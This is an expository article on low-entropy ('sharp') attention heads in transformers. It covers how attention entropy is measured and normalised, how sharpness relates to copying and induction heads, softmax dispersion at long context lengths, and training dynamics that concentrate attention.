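# Sharp attention heads: low-entropy attention and its link to copying

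## Attention heads, copying and the entropy measure of sharpness

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Its attention heads are units that, at each position in a text, take a weighted average of information from other positions. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Broad heads spread their weight thinly over all the positions they can reach, while sharp heads put nearly all of it on a few. Researchers usually measure sharpness by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when one position has all the weight and largest when every position has the same weight.

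Much of the interest in sharp heads comes from copying. Language models readily repeat words from earlier in the text, such as a surname or a variable name in a program, and a head that has to copy one particular word would seem to do best by attending to that word and little else. But the low-entropy heads in a trained model may not be the ones that copy, and they may not form a separate class. Both questions are empirical, and the answers depend partly on the measure of sharpness, which varies between studies.

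### From text to attention weights

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Every layer then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the parts of the model communicate. An attention head reads from the stream at some positions and adds its result to the stream at another. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to study, or delete, a single head.

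An attention head reading at one position, called the query position, can draw on a set of key positions. It multiplies the vector at the query position by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at each key position by another to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention logit for that pair, a raw score that can be any number. Most models also divide the scores by a constant to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all the results, so the weights are all positive and sum to 1.

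The exponential in softmax matters for sharpness because it turns differences between logits into ratios between weights. If one key out of eight has a logit about 4.5 higher than each of the others, it receives about ninety times the weight of any one of them, or roughly 0.93 compared with 0.01 for each of the others. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even a very sharp head puts a little weight on every unmasked position.

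The number of positions a query can attend to depends on the model. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask hides everything after the query, so the tenth token can attend to ten positions (including itself) and the thousandth to a thousand. In models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, and in most transformers for images and protein sequences, every query can attend to the whole input.

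### Where a head looks and what it writes

After computing its attention weights, the head multiplies the vector at each key position by a value matrix, averages the results using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the query position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

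They use a thought experiment to show that the split is more than a notational convenience. A model with only attention layers runs on a text while every head's attention weights are recorded, then runs again with those weights frozen. On the second run the model's output is a linear function of the tokens, because the heads are non-linear only in how they compute the attention weights. The split also has a drawback. In the small one-layer models they analysed, a single head that raises the odds of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit matches "keep" with both "in" and "at", and the OV circuit, whose only input is "keep", promotes "mind" and "bay" in either case.

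A head's OV circuit determines whether it copies, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that token or something with the same meaning. One can test for this without running the model on any text, by multiplying the relevant weight matrices into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the output score of another. In a head that copies, the diagonal entries, which show each token's effect on its own score, tend strongly to be positive. Elhage and colleagues summarize the table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own score, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copied to a significant degree.

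They do not treat the test as proof of copying, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. In somewhat larger models, they also often saw heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense, though it repeats no word. Still, the eigenvalues agreed with their manual inspection and with the other definitions of copying they tried.

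This test does not use attention weights, so a head can be sharp without copying. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, and suggest that these heads may be erasing information from the residual stream. Such a head has a very sharp attention pattern, but its output is closer to the reverse of a copy.

Neither circuit shows whether the model depends on the head. Researchers test whether the head is necessary by ablation, which means removing its output or replacing it with an average, then measuring how much worse the model does. A small effect is weaker evidence than a large one, since another head may do the same job and make up for the loss. Activation patching tests whether the head can restore a result. Researchers run the model on a corrupted input, insert the output that the head gave on the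 clean input, and measure how much of the original answer comes back.

### The entropy of one query, and of a head

Suppose a query position can see n positions, with attention weights a₁ to aₙ. The entropy of those weights is

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + aₙ log aₙ),

where a weight of zero counts for nothing. If one position has all the weight, H is 0. If every position has weight 1/n, H reaches its maximum, log n. Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy, H / log n, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the base of the logarithm. Raw entropy does depend on it, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

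A head that puts a weight of 0.93 on one of eight positions and 0.01 on each of the other seven has an attention entropy of 0.39 nats. Dividing by the maximum for eight positions, 2.08 nats, gives a normalised entropy of about 0.19. The normalised entropy is 0.33 for an even split between two positions and 1 for a uniform spread over all eight. Entropy is sensitive to small weights. In the first example, the seven small weights hold only 7 per cent of the attention but contribute 0.32 of the 0.39 nats, while the large weight contributes 0.07.

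The entropy H is easier to picture as e^H, the number of positions over which evenly spread attention would have the same entropy. For the example above, e^H is about 1.5.

Averaging the entropy over queries and then over texts gives one figure for a head. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) describe a fully specified version in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of how models trained on protein sequences detect repeated segments. For each head, they take the entropy of every amino acid's attention weights, divide by the log of the sequence length, and average over the amino acids in each protein and then over some 3,000 proteins. Earlier, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) computed an average entropy in nats for every head in BERT. It reported that some heads, especially in the lower layers, were so broad that they typically gave no single word more than a tenth of their attention. The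 output of such a head is roughly an undifferentiated mixture of the vectors in the sentence.

### Choices that move the number

The formula leaves several choices open, starting with the denominator. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models integrate evidence, divides by the log of the number of keys the query can see. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses attention entropy to sort the tokens of a model's reasoning during training, does the same. This is the safe choice in a left-to-right model, because dividing by the log of the full text length makes early queries look sharp just because they are early. For example, if the tenth token of a 1,000-token text spreads its attention evenly over the ten positions it can see, it scores only 0.33.

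Averaging over queries does not remove the error. A head that attended uniformly at every query of a 1,000-token text should score 1, but with the full-length denominator it averages about 0.86, and in a 64-token text about 0.77. (The first token sees only itself, so its entropy and maximum entropy are both zero, and it is safer to leave it out.) These problems do not affect the protein models of Pomerants and colleagues, which read in both directions, so the visible length is always the full length.

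Even with the right denominator, normalised entropy is not fully comparable across text lengths. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over four positions, its normalised entropy is 0.50 in a text of 16 tokens and 0.17 in a text of 4,096, though its behaviour is the same. If it instead spreads its attention evenly over an eighth of the visible positions, its normalised entropy rises from 0.25 to 0.75 between the same two lengths. Li and colleagues normalise because raw entropy grows mechanically as the visible context gets longer, which is true of any head that attends to more positions as the text grows. For a head that always attends to a fixed number of positions, raw entropy is the steadier measure. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on what one assumes the head is doing, which is often what one is trying to find out.

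*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in data tables. These heads attend over blocks of table columns. One of the paper's two tasks had 4 blocks and the other had 35, so the largest possible raw entropy differed by a factor of about 2.6, and the paper normalised entropy for that reason. One head in the first layer then scored 0.22 on both tasks, which is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1.4 of the 4 blocks and about 2.2 of the 35. These spreads are similar, but on the 35-block task the head usually reads from more than one block.

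The order of operations can distort the measure more than the denominator does. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never smaller than the average of the entropies. Gupta and colleagues warn that averaging the attention maps of many samples before taking the entropy therefore systematically overstates it. Suppose a head puts all its weight on position 3 in one text of eight tokens and all its weight on position 7 in another. Its entropy is zero both times, but the averaged map has 0.5 on each of those two positions and a normalised entropy of 0.33.

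Averaging attention maps across texts before computing entropy biases the result more for some heads than for others. A head that always attends to the previous token has the same map in every text, so averaging doesn't change it. But if a head attends to particular content, its attention falls on different positions in different texts, and averaging spreads it out. Copying heads are of this second kind because they have to find their content wherever it occurs, so averaging first would hide sharpness in the heads where it is of most interest.

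The same goes for averaging over heads. If eight heads each put all their weight on a different one of eight positions, each head scores 0, but their average is uniform and scores 1. *Counting on Thinking* computes entropy before averaging over heads. For its plots of attention in single games, it selects a small set of heads that carry most of the attention to the items of interest, on the grounds that individual heads specialise and a general average would mix unrelated functions. Li and colleagues instead average the attention of all heads in one layer and then take the entropy. This is defensible for their purpose, which is to measure how widely the model gathers support for a given token, but their figures cannot be used to determine whether any single head is sharp.

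The entropy also depends on which positions are included. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, work with models that cut an image into 64 patches and add one extra token with no place in the image. They drop that token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Pomerants and colleagues keep the markers at the start and end of a protein as keys, though not as queries. This choice can change the result considerably, because many heads put a large share of their attention on a marker or on the first token of the text (researchers call such a position an attention sink). Suppose a head attends to eight positions, with 0.9 of the weight on the first and the other 0.1 spread evenly over the rest. Its normalised entropy is 0.25, which makes it a sharp head. Dropping the first position and rescaling the rest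 raises the entropy to 1, the maximum, so the same head then counts as being as broad as possible.

*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a paper on choosing which heads to remove from a model, reviews average entropy as one criterion. It cautions that the many tiny weights in long sequences can cause numerical errors because computers have finite precision, and that the calculation may even fail to return a valid number. Both the TabPFN study and the vision study add 10⁻¹² inside the logarithm to guard against this. The formula in *Greedy-Gnorm* also has no denominator, so a long sentence can raise a head's score merely by being long.

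### Different heads with the same score

Averaging entropy over queries discards information, so heads that behave differently can have the same mean. A head that puts all its weight on one position for half its queries and attends uniformly for the other half has a mean normalised entropy of 0.5. So does a head that always spreads its attention evenly over eight of 64 positions. A head that always gives 0.65 of its weight to one position and scatters the rest over the other 63 also has a mean of about 0.5, because many small weights together add a lot of entropy.

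Other measures can distinguish these heads. The simplest is the largest single weight at each query, averaged over queries. A saturation count records how often a weight exceeds a threshold close to 1, such as 0.95. A top-k entropy uses only the k largest weights, for example by rescaling them to sum to 1 and taking their normalised entropy. The values for the three heads just described are as follows (all figures are illustrative arithmetic for 64 visible positions).

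| Attention pattern | Normalised entropy | Mean largest weight | Queries with a weight above 0.95 | Top-8 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one position for half the queries, uniform for the rest | 0.50 | 0.51 | half | 0.50 |
| Always even over eight positions | 0.50 | 0.13 | none | 1.00 |
| Always 0.65 on one position, the remainder even | 0.50 | 0.65 | none | 0.16 |

Each alternative misses something. The largest weight ignores everything but the peak. A saturation count treats weights of 0.94 and 0.01 alike, so it would miss the head with 0.93 on one of eight positions. Top-k entropy makes the head in the last row look very sharp because it discards a third of that head's attention. Alongside entropy, Li and colleagues count the positions needed to accumulate a fixed share of the weight. The head in the last row needs 46 of 64 positions to reach 90 per cent, so it looks broad on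 this measure. They also report that raw, top-k and fixed-position versions of attention entropy separated their high-entropy tokens from their low-entropy ones in the same qualitative way. This is some reassurance, although the result concerns tokens and a whole layer's attention rather than individual heads.

Some heads are sharp at some queries but not at others. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026), a paper on making models handle long contexts more efficiently, plots each head's entropy query by query. In what it calls rigid heads, the entropy stays below a very small value, such as 10⁻⁵, at every query, which puts more than 0.999999 of the weight on a single position. In dynamic heads, the entropy rises and falls from one query to the next. A head's mean entropy can identify it as rigid, because the mean is practically zero only if the entropy is very low at almost every query, but it cannot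 distinguish a dynamic head from one whose entropy stays moderate.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removes heads from language models to reduce their verbatim recall of training text. It reports both mean entropy and saturation counts because the remaining heads may be mostly diffuse but still peak occasionally on memorised passages. Mean entropy would reflect the overall diffuseness, but the saturation count would be needed to detect the peaks. The paper divides both figures by the number of heads still active, because otherwise a smaller model would show fewer peaks simply by having fewer heads.

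The protein study gives the clearest measurement of heads that are sharp only some of the time. It scores each head on how much higher its largest weight is for queries inside a repeated segment than for queries elsewhere. In ESM-3, one of the study's two models, the score averages 1.003 for induction heads, which find the matching position in the other copy of a repeat and reproduce what is there. The score is logarithmic, so their peaks are about 2.7 times as high inside repeats. Heads that attend at a fixed distance from the query score close to zero because they are equally sharp everywhere. They therefore have a lower mean entropy than the induction heads (0.324 against 0.537), even though the induction heads do the copying.

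Entropy also doesn't measure how far away a head attends or whether the head matters to the model. A head with low entropy may attend to its immediate neighbour or to something at the far side of the image, so Santiago Toledo and Martínez pair entropy with the mean attention distance, which averages how far away the attended patches lie. In TabPFN, on a task where the target is the product of two inputs plus a third, two of the three heads in the first layer were equally sharp, with a normalised entropy of 0.22 each. Gupta and colleagues found that ablating one of them, Head 2, changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of either other head at any layer. Ablating Head 0 in the first layer had almost no effect. Patching would not have revealed this difference, because the best restoration was similar for all three heads.

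They conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to be necessary to the prediction. The claim that it is not sufficient holds up well, within the limits of one small model family and two artificial tasks. The claim that it is necessary looks doubtful on their own figures, because a head with broad attention also seems able to contribute to the prediction. Head 1's entropy never fell below 0.61 at any of the five layers where they report it, yet ablating the head on the larger task had an effect of up to 0.035 standard deviations, nearly half that of the most important head.

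### Cut-offs in use

The field does not appear to have an agreed entropy threshold below which a head counts as sharp. The most explicit threshold comes from *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which studies models that pass their input through the same layers several times. It classes a head as local or sharp if its entropy is below 1.0 and as a broad broadcast head if its entropy is above 4.0. Of the 100 heads it examines, 2 are sharp, 7 are broad, 86 are in a general class, and 5 are labelled by position (3 attend to the previous token and 2 to the current one). The labels of individual heads were stable over all six passes through the layers.

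Those thresholds are in nats and are not normalised. An entropy of 1.0 corresponds to an even spread over about 2.7 positions, and an entropy of 4.0 to an even spread over about 55, whatever the length of the text. On the normalised scale, the sharpness threshold of 1.0 would be 0.24 for a query with 64 visible positions and 0.12 for one with 4,096, so it has no fixed equivalent in studies that normalise. The count of two sharp heads may also be too low. The five classes add up to exactly 100, which suggests that each head has a single label, and the paper describes one previous-token specialist with an entropy of 0.30. If that head is in the previous-token class, more than two heads fall below the threshold.

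The other limits are of little use as a standard. *From Rigid to Dynamic* gives 10⁻⁵ as an example of how low entropy gets in rigid heads, which is so strict that the head with 0.93 on one position would exceed it by a factor of nearly 40,000. Li and colleagues use a relative rule, taking the bottom and top 20 per cent, but they apply it to the tokens within a response. A relative rule also always classifies some items as sharp, even when none are sharp in absolute terms.

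Pomerants and colleagues group heads with a clustering algorithm instead of a cut-off. The algorithm uses a set of features for each head, including attention entropy. They applied it to the heads that matter for completing repeats, 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of the 648 in a second model, ESM-C. It found three groups in each model, with the following averages.

| Group of heads | Entropy, ESM-3 | Entropy, ESM-C | Induction score, ESM-3 | Induction score, ESM-C |
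|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance from the query | 0.324 | 0.306 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Induction | 0.537 | 0.503 | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Drawn to particular amino acids | 0.765 | 0.706 | 0.045 | 0.041 |

An entropy cutoff of 0.5 would classify the average induction head in both models as broad, though only just. The induction score is the mean of two non-negative parts, one for attending to the matching position and one for copying, which is the degree to which the head promotes the token it attends to most. The fixed-distance heads, the sharpest in the table, have an average induction score of 0.026, so their average copying score can be at most 0.052. Choosing heads from this sample by low mean entropy would therefore have turned up mostly heads that aren't copiers. The sample is a selected one, however, and protein models differ considerably from language models.

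### Entropies that measure something else

Several other quantities in this literature also go by the name of entropy, and they are easy to confuse with the entropy of attention. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is high when many continuations are about equally likely. Li and colleagues compared it with attention entropy over 97,995 tokens and found a weak correlation of −0.19. An uncertain step in an argument may rest on two or three premises, and a predictable one may draw on a whole page. (Their attention figures are for a layer, as before, so the correlation for single heads could differ.)

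Entropy can also be measured over what an individual head writes. The labels "steadfast" and "wavering" sort heads by the entropy of their effect on a set of answer options, so a steadfast head may still attend broadly. The protein study computes a similar quantity, which it calls vocabulary entropy. It treats the head's output at the masked position directly as a set of scores over the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and takes their normalised entropy. A low value means the head is promoting a small number of tokens. In both ESM-3 and ESM-C, the induction heads have the lowest vocabulary entropy, although other heads have sharper attention. In ESM-3 their value is 0.15, against 0.478 for the fixed-distance heads and 0.564 for those that attend to particular amino acids. The gaps are smaller in ESM-C, where the corresponding values are 0.445, 0.602 and 0.650.

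## Theory: why copying favours sharp attention, and when it does not need it

We expect copying heads to have low entropy because a head writes a weighted average, so any weight on other items mixes them into the copy. A little algebra shows how large a difference in logits copying requires, and how that difference grows with the length of the text.

### The margin that a clean copy needs

Suppose a query can see n positions, and the logit of the wanted position exceeds all the others, which are equal, by a margin d. Softmax then gives the wanted position a weight of

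w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−d)).

Solving for the margin gives d = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)). The first term depends only on the number of competitors, and the second only on how clean the copy has to be. For n = 1,000 and a weight of 0.95, the second term is 2.94 and the margin is about 9.85. The normalised entropy is then about 0.08, the maximum for that weight and length, because spreading the remaining 0.05 evenly maximises entropy.

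If the text grows to 100,000 tokens and the margin stays at 9.85, the weight on the wanted position falls to about 0.16 and the normalised entropy rises to 0.88. Keeping the weight at 0.95 would take a margin of 14.46, and the required margin grows by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives the same rule as a requirement that the margin divided by the temperature exceed about log n. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, so lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them.

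A head can still copy with a weight of 0.16 on the wanted position, because that is about 19,000 times the weight on any other position. If the value vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the 99,999 unwanted ones mostly cancel, and their sum is about a sixtieth of the wanted one's contribution. The head then writes a faint copy, which other heads and layers may drown out because they add to the same residual stream. If the unwanted value vectors share a component, that component doesn't cancel, and it enters the output with a weight of 0.84. Strictly, copying requires that the wanted item stand out in the average, which a weight near 1 guarantees whatever the other values are.

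### Copies without a peak, and peaks without a copy

The derivation assumed that the wanted item occurs once. Suppose it occurs eight times in a text of 1,000 tokens, and a head splits its attention evenly over the eight occurrences. The copy is still perfect, because the average of eight identical vectors is the same vector. But the normalised entropy is ln 8 / ln 1,000, or 0.30, nearly four times the maximum for a head that gives 0.95 to a single position. The head also needs a smaller margin, about 7.8 instead of 9.85, to put a combined weight of 0.95 on the eight occurrences. If one word filled half the text, a head could copy it perfectly with a normalised entropy of 0.90.

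In a trained model, the eight vectors are rarely identical, because earlier layers add information about the surrounding text. Averaging them keeps what they have in common, including the word's identity. An induction head instead reads the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and these can differ. If "Anna" came before "Karenina" six times and before "Pavlovna" twice, attending equally to the eight positions promotes both names, with "Karenina" promoted three times as strongly. This is a reasonable prediction, but not really a copy of a single item.

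Low entropy isn't sufficient for copying either, as the fixed-distance heads in the protein models showed. In the extreme case, a head attends almost entirely to an attention sink, so its normalised entropy is near zero and its output is much the same at every query. A cut-off at 0.1 would select this head and reject the one that copies from eight places.

### Why softmax attention spreads out

The drop from 0.95 to 0.16 is an example of dispersion, the spreading of softmax attention over more positions as the input grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dispersion must eventually happen in a large family of transformers. They begin with a lemma about softmax alone. If the logits of n items lie between two bounds that stay fixed as n grows, and the distance between the bounds is the spread δ, then at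 any temperature θ above zero each weight lies between e^(−δ/θ)/n and e^(δ/θ)/n. Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so no item can keep a fixed share of the attention as n grows.

The theorem shows that a transformer's logits stay within fixed bounds if the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, the model consists of continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention layers, the head attends to the whole input, and the temperature is above zero. A finite set of input vectors lies in a compact (closed and bounded) region. A continuous layer maps this region to another compact region, and attention only averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the same bounds. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore lie in regions whose size doesn't depend on the input length n, so their dot products have fixed bounds. The lemma then implies that for any threshold above zero,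 however small, there is an input length at which every weight in the head falls below it.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if one of its assumptions is dropped. A head that can attend only to the last hundred tokens never has more than a hundred competing tokens. The theorem also doesn't cover a head with ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers each logit in proportion to the distance from the query, because the logits then have no lower bound. Such a head can keep attending to the previous token in a text of any length, but ALiBi doesn't help a head that has to attend to something far back.

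The theorem also doesn't specify how long the text must be before dispersion affects a head, which depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two of Google's Gemma models and found average spreads of 5.69 in the smaller and 5.82 in the larger. At a temperature of 1, a spread of 5.69 over 4,000 positions limits the largest weight to about 0.07, so a typical head could not have given most of its attention to any single token. But the widest spreads were 14.78, which allows a weight of 0.998 at that length, and 32.74, which would allow 0.95 even among a trillion tokens. Dispersion therefore tightly limits most heads in these models but limits a few only at much greater lengths, and a head that cleanly copies single tokens from long texts would have to be one of those few.

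### Tests of remedies

Veličković and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy in a one-head model trained to find the largest item in sets of at most 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 items, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384.

Lowering the temperature makes attention sharper. At zero, attention goes entirely to the item with the highest logit, so it cannot disperse. But large transformers tend to train badly at zero temperature, and switching a trained model to it harms performance wherever the wrong item has the highest logit. Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature at each query by an amount that depends on its attention entropy. This raised the accuracy to 57.7 per cent on sets of 1,024 items and to 14.0 per cent on sets of 16,384. The gains are statistically significant but small, and the researchers call their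 method ad hoc.

Mohsenvand's experiments help to explain why they are so small. In larger sets, the best item leads the second-best by less, so errors of a few thousandths of the range in a network's learned scores, harmless among 16 items, can put the wrong item first among thousands. Changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking. (In networks that run the same layer repeatedly, small errors also accumulate from loop to loop.) Where the ranking is right, lower temperatures work very well. Mohsenvand trained networks to detect valid combinations in the card game SET with 8 cards on the table. With 364 cards, they were right 72.0 per cent of the time, but multiplying their scores by 8, equivalent to dividing the temperature by 8, raised this to 99.7 per cent.

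Another approach makes the logits grow with the input length n. Scalable softmax multiplies them by s log n, where s is a scaling parameter. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for data tables, calls dispersion "attention fading" and cites a theoretical analysis according to which log n scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp. The margin formula shows why this scaling can work. A gap of g becomes s·g·ln n, so the weight is 1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−sg)), which tends to 1 as n grows if sg is greater than 1 and to 0 if it is less. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which attributes failures to find the right document among very many to dispersion, considers this scaling and two alternatives. One adds a learned constant to the denominator of softmax, so that a head writes little when nothing matches well. The other restricts attention to selected documents, which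 reduces n itself.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replace softmax with α-entmax, which gives every score below a threshold a weight of exactly zero, so extra distractors below the threshold get no attention. They define complete dispersion as a normalised entropy that tends to 1 as the input grows, which happens with softmax whenever the logits are bounded. With entmax, if only k positions keep any weight, the entropy cannot exceed log k, however long the text. Their own version, ASEntmax, also multiplies the logits by a learned factor that depends on length and content, because a fixed temperature can cut off too many positions or too few. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of answers with every token correct.

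| Task | Length, as a multiple of training | Softmax | Scalable softmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 16 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Copy | 64 | 85.5 | 95.8 | 86.6 |
| Associative recall | 64 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Associative recall | 256 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Associative recall | 1,024 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 95.3 |
| Reverse | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Reverse | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| Sort | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |

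In associative recall, the model sees pairs of keys and values and must give the value for a key. ASEntmax has a large advantage on this task at the greatest length, and an even clearer one in reversing and sorting. (For associative recall at 256 times the training length, the paper's text gives ASEntmax 96.4 per cent, but its table gives 99.0.) In plain copying, however, exact zeros make almost no difference, and scalable softmax does best. Ordinary softmax's copying score of 85.5 per cent understates its accuracy per token, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Over thousands of tokens, that score corresponds to about one error in ten thousand tokens or fewer, if errors are independent. Half the heads in all these models used ALiBi, so the softmax baseline already had some protection from dispersion.

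The copying result for entmax without the learned scaling is best ignored, because four of its figures are identical to those for the reversal task. But a test on language models separates the effect of exact zeros from that of scaling. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models of 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and had them retrieve a passkey from filler text. At 16,000 tokens, softmax succeeded in 0.8 per cent of cases and unscaled entmax in 1.2 per cent, while scalable softmax succeeded in 75.2 per cent and ASEntmax in 97.4 per cent. Scaling therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and exact zeros helped only when combined with it.

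Long copies can also fail for reasons other than dispersion. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports how well models predict each next token of a natural text when the same text appears earlier in the context. A pretrained softmax model predicted 95.4 per cent of tokens correctly with a source of 2,048 tokens, where source and copy together just filled its training window, but only 33 per cent with a source of 4,096. After fine-tuning on copying, its accuracy was perfect for sources up to 4,096 tokens but fell to 3 per cent at 8,192. If the margin stays the same, doubling the length lowers an attention weight of 0.95 only to about 0.90, so dispersion alone cannot explain drops this large. A more likely cause is the position encoding, which has to represent distances that never occurred in training.

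Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, leave the attention weights alone and instead rescale the attention layer's output to a standard size, an operation known as post-normalisation. Their main task is to give equal probability to every token that has not yet appeared in the input, which a one-layer model can do with perfectly uniform attention. They prove that if such a model separates absent tokens from present ones by an output margin of C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a further condition on balance, it still separates them at length s, but by a margin of only 2C/s. Averaging over more positions weakens the signal without changing which tokens rank higher. They report that post-normalisation, their remedy for this weakening, improved performance on longer inputs in their own task, in finding a maximum and in several formal languages.

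Post-normalisation strengthens a faint output but, despite the title, doesn't sharpen the attention pattern or change the head's entropy at that layer. It could recover the copy with a weight of 0.16 in the example above, provided the unwanted values cancel. If they don't, it amplifies them too. The theorem covers only a single layer with a single head, uniform attention and no positional information.

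### Why training produces sharp heads

Attention usually starts close to uniform, so training has to build up the large logit margin that a clean copy of a single item needs. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculate how much data this takes in a simple case. Their model has one layer with one attention head, and the correct output at each position is the token just before it. The tokens are random and independent, so the head can succeed only by becoming a previous-token head, which is the first part of the circuit behind induction heads.

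Their theory is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution over the model's weights and derives the most probable attention pattern after P training sequences. The symmetry of the task reduces this pattern to two numbers, which measure how far the head attends uniformly and how far it attends to the previous token. In the softmax case, the prior penalises the square of the logit margin (the d of the earlier formula), while the evidence in favour of copying grows with P. Uniform attention needs no margin, so it is the most probable pattern when there is little data, but copying becomes more probable as P grows. Because the two solutions are separate local maxima of the probability, the best pattern jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes.

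In the worked case, the jump comes at about 300 training sequences. For long sequences, the data needed grows roughly as n(ln n)², where n is the sequence length. The squared logarithm comes from the margin of about ln n that a head needs to single out one position.

With linear attention, which omits the exponential and divides the raw scores by n, the head develops more gradually. At first it ignores the context. It then begins to pool all positions equally, after a continuous (second-order) transition that occurs at 23 sequences in the theory but near 100 in the account of the experiments. From about 322 sequences, the copying pattern gradually takes over without a second transition. Linear attention also needs more data, in an amount that grows as n^(3/2) times the square root of the vocabulary size. Ordinarily trained networks closely matched the predictions for both kinds of attention,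 though the linear comparison includes only the runs that found the best solution.

The calculation is heavily simplified. It gives the model the copying target directly, whereas a language model has to learn that copying helps predict text. It also assumes a very wide model and strong regularisation. The transition occurs as the quantity of data varies, which is different from a sudden change during one training run. The head copies from a fixed distance, so the result explains little about how a head learns to search for matching content.

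In that account, heads become sharp because the task requires it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, EPFL, 2026) gives a reason why they may become sharp even when the task doesn't require it. The model in the paper has trainable value vectors and attention scores, and the loss depends only on the attention-weighted average of the values. Many combinations give the same average, including uniform attention over suitable values. Yet with the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-way classification, training moves attention towards a single position, whose weight approaches 1.

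The cause is a feedback loop between attention weights and value vectors. A value vector receives training updates in proportion to its attention weight, and a position's attention score rises when its value vector is more useful than the weighted average. A position that starts with a slightly more useful value therefore gains attention, learns faster and pulls further ahead. Under logistic loss, this process never quite stops, because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little. When the task is to match a fixed target vector, the error vanishes sooner and attention becomes only partly concentrated. The effect disappears if sigmoid functions replace softmax, so that positions don't compete for a fixed total of attention.

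Varre and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a classification task in which every input token reveals the correct class, so the model can succeed with any attention pattern. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, changing a single token often reversed the prediction, which suggests that the model relied on very few tokens. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness, because different heads learned to attend to different tokens. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in whether they used softmax or sigmoid attention. The softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their total weight on the top position.

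These results make low entropy weaker evidence of a head's function, because it may be merely a by-product of how softmax models learn. But the proof treats the attention scores as free parameters instead of computing them from the tokens, and it relies on a gradient that always points along one fixed direction. It also includes nothing like the penalty on large margins in the theory of Lavie and colleagues. Weight decay imposes such a penalty in practice, so it would probably keep attention from concentrating entirely on a single position.

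Repetition in the training data affects how soon sharp attention appears. In the toy model in *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), the input is a sequence of random vectors, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last one. The model has to learn both the transformation and where to attend. The attention on the relevant position follows the same formula as w above. The margin starts at zero, so every position starts with a weight of 1/n. This dilutes the signal, so the model learns the transformation slowly, and it cannot learn where to attend until the transformation is partly right. After that, progress on each speeds up the other, and the loss drops abruptly. The length of the plateau before the drop is roughly proportional to n times the square root of the number of dimensions.

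If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, its initial share of the attention is B times as large, and the plateau is about 1/B as long. The model also doesn't need to learn such sharp attention, as in the example with eight occurrences. Repetition across training examples helps too, because when the same vector often fills the relevant position, the model learns the transformation for that vector early, which gives the attention a better signal and speeds up learning for the other vectors. With 64 dimensions and the same vector in place 40 per cent of the time, the theory predicts a plateau less than a third as long.

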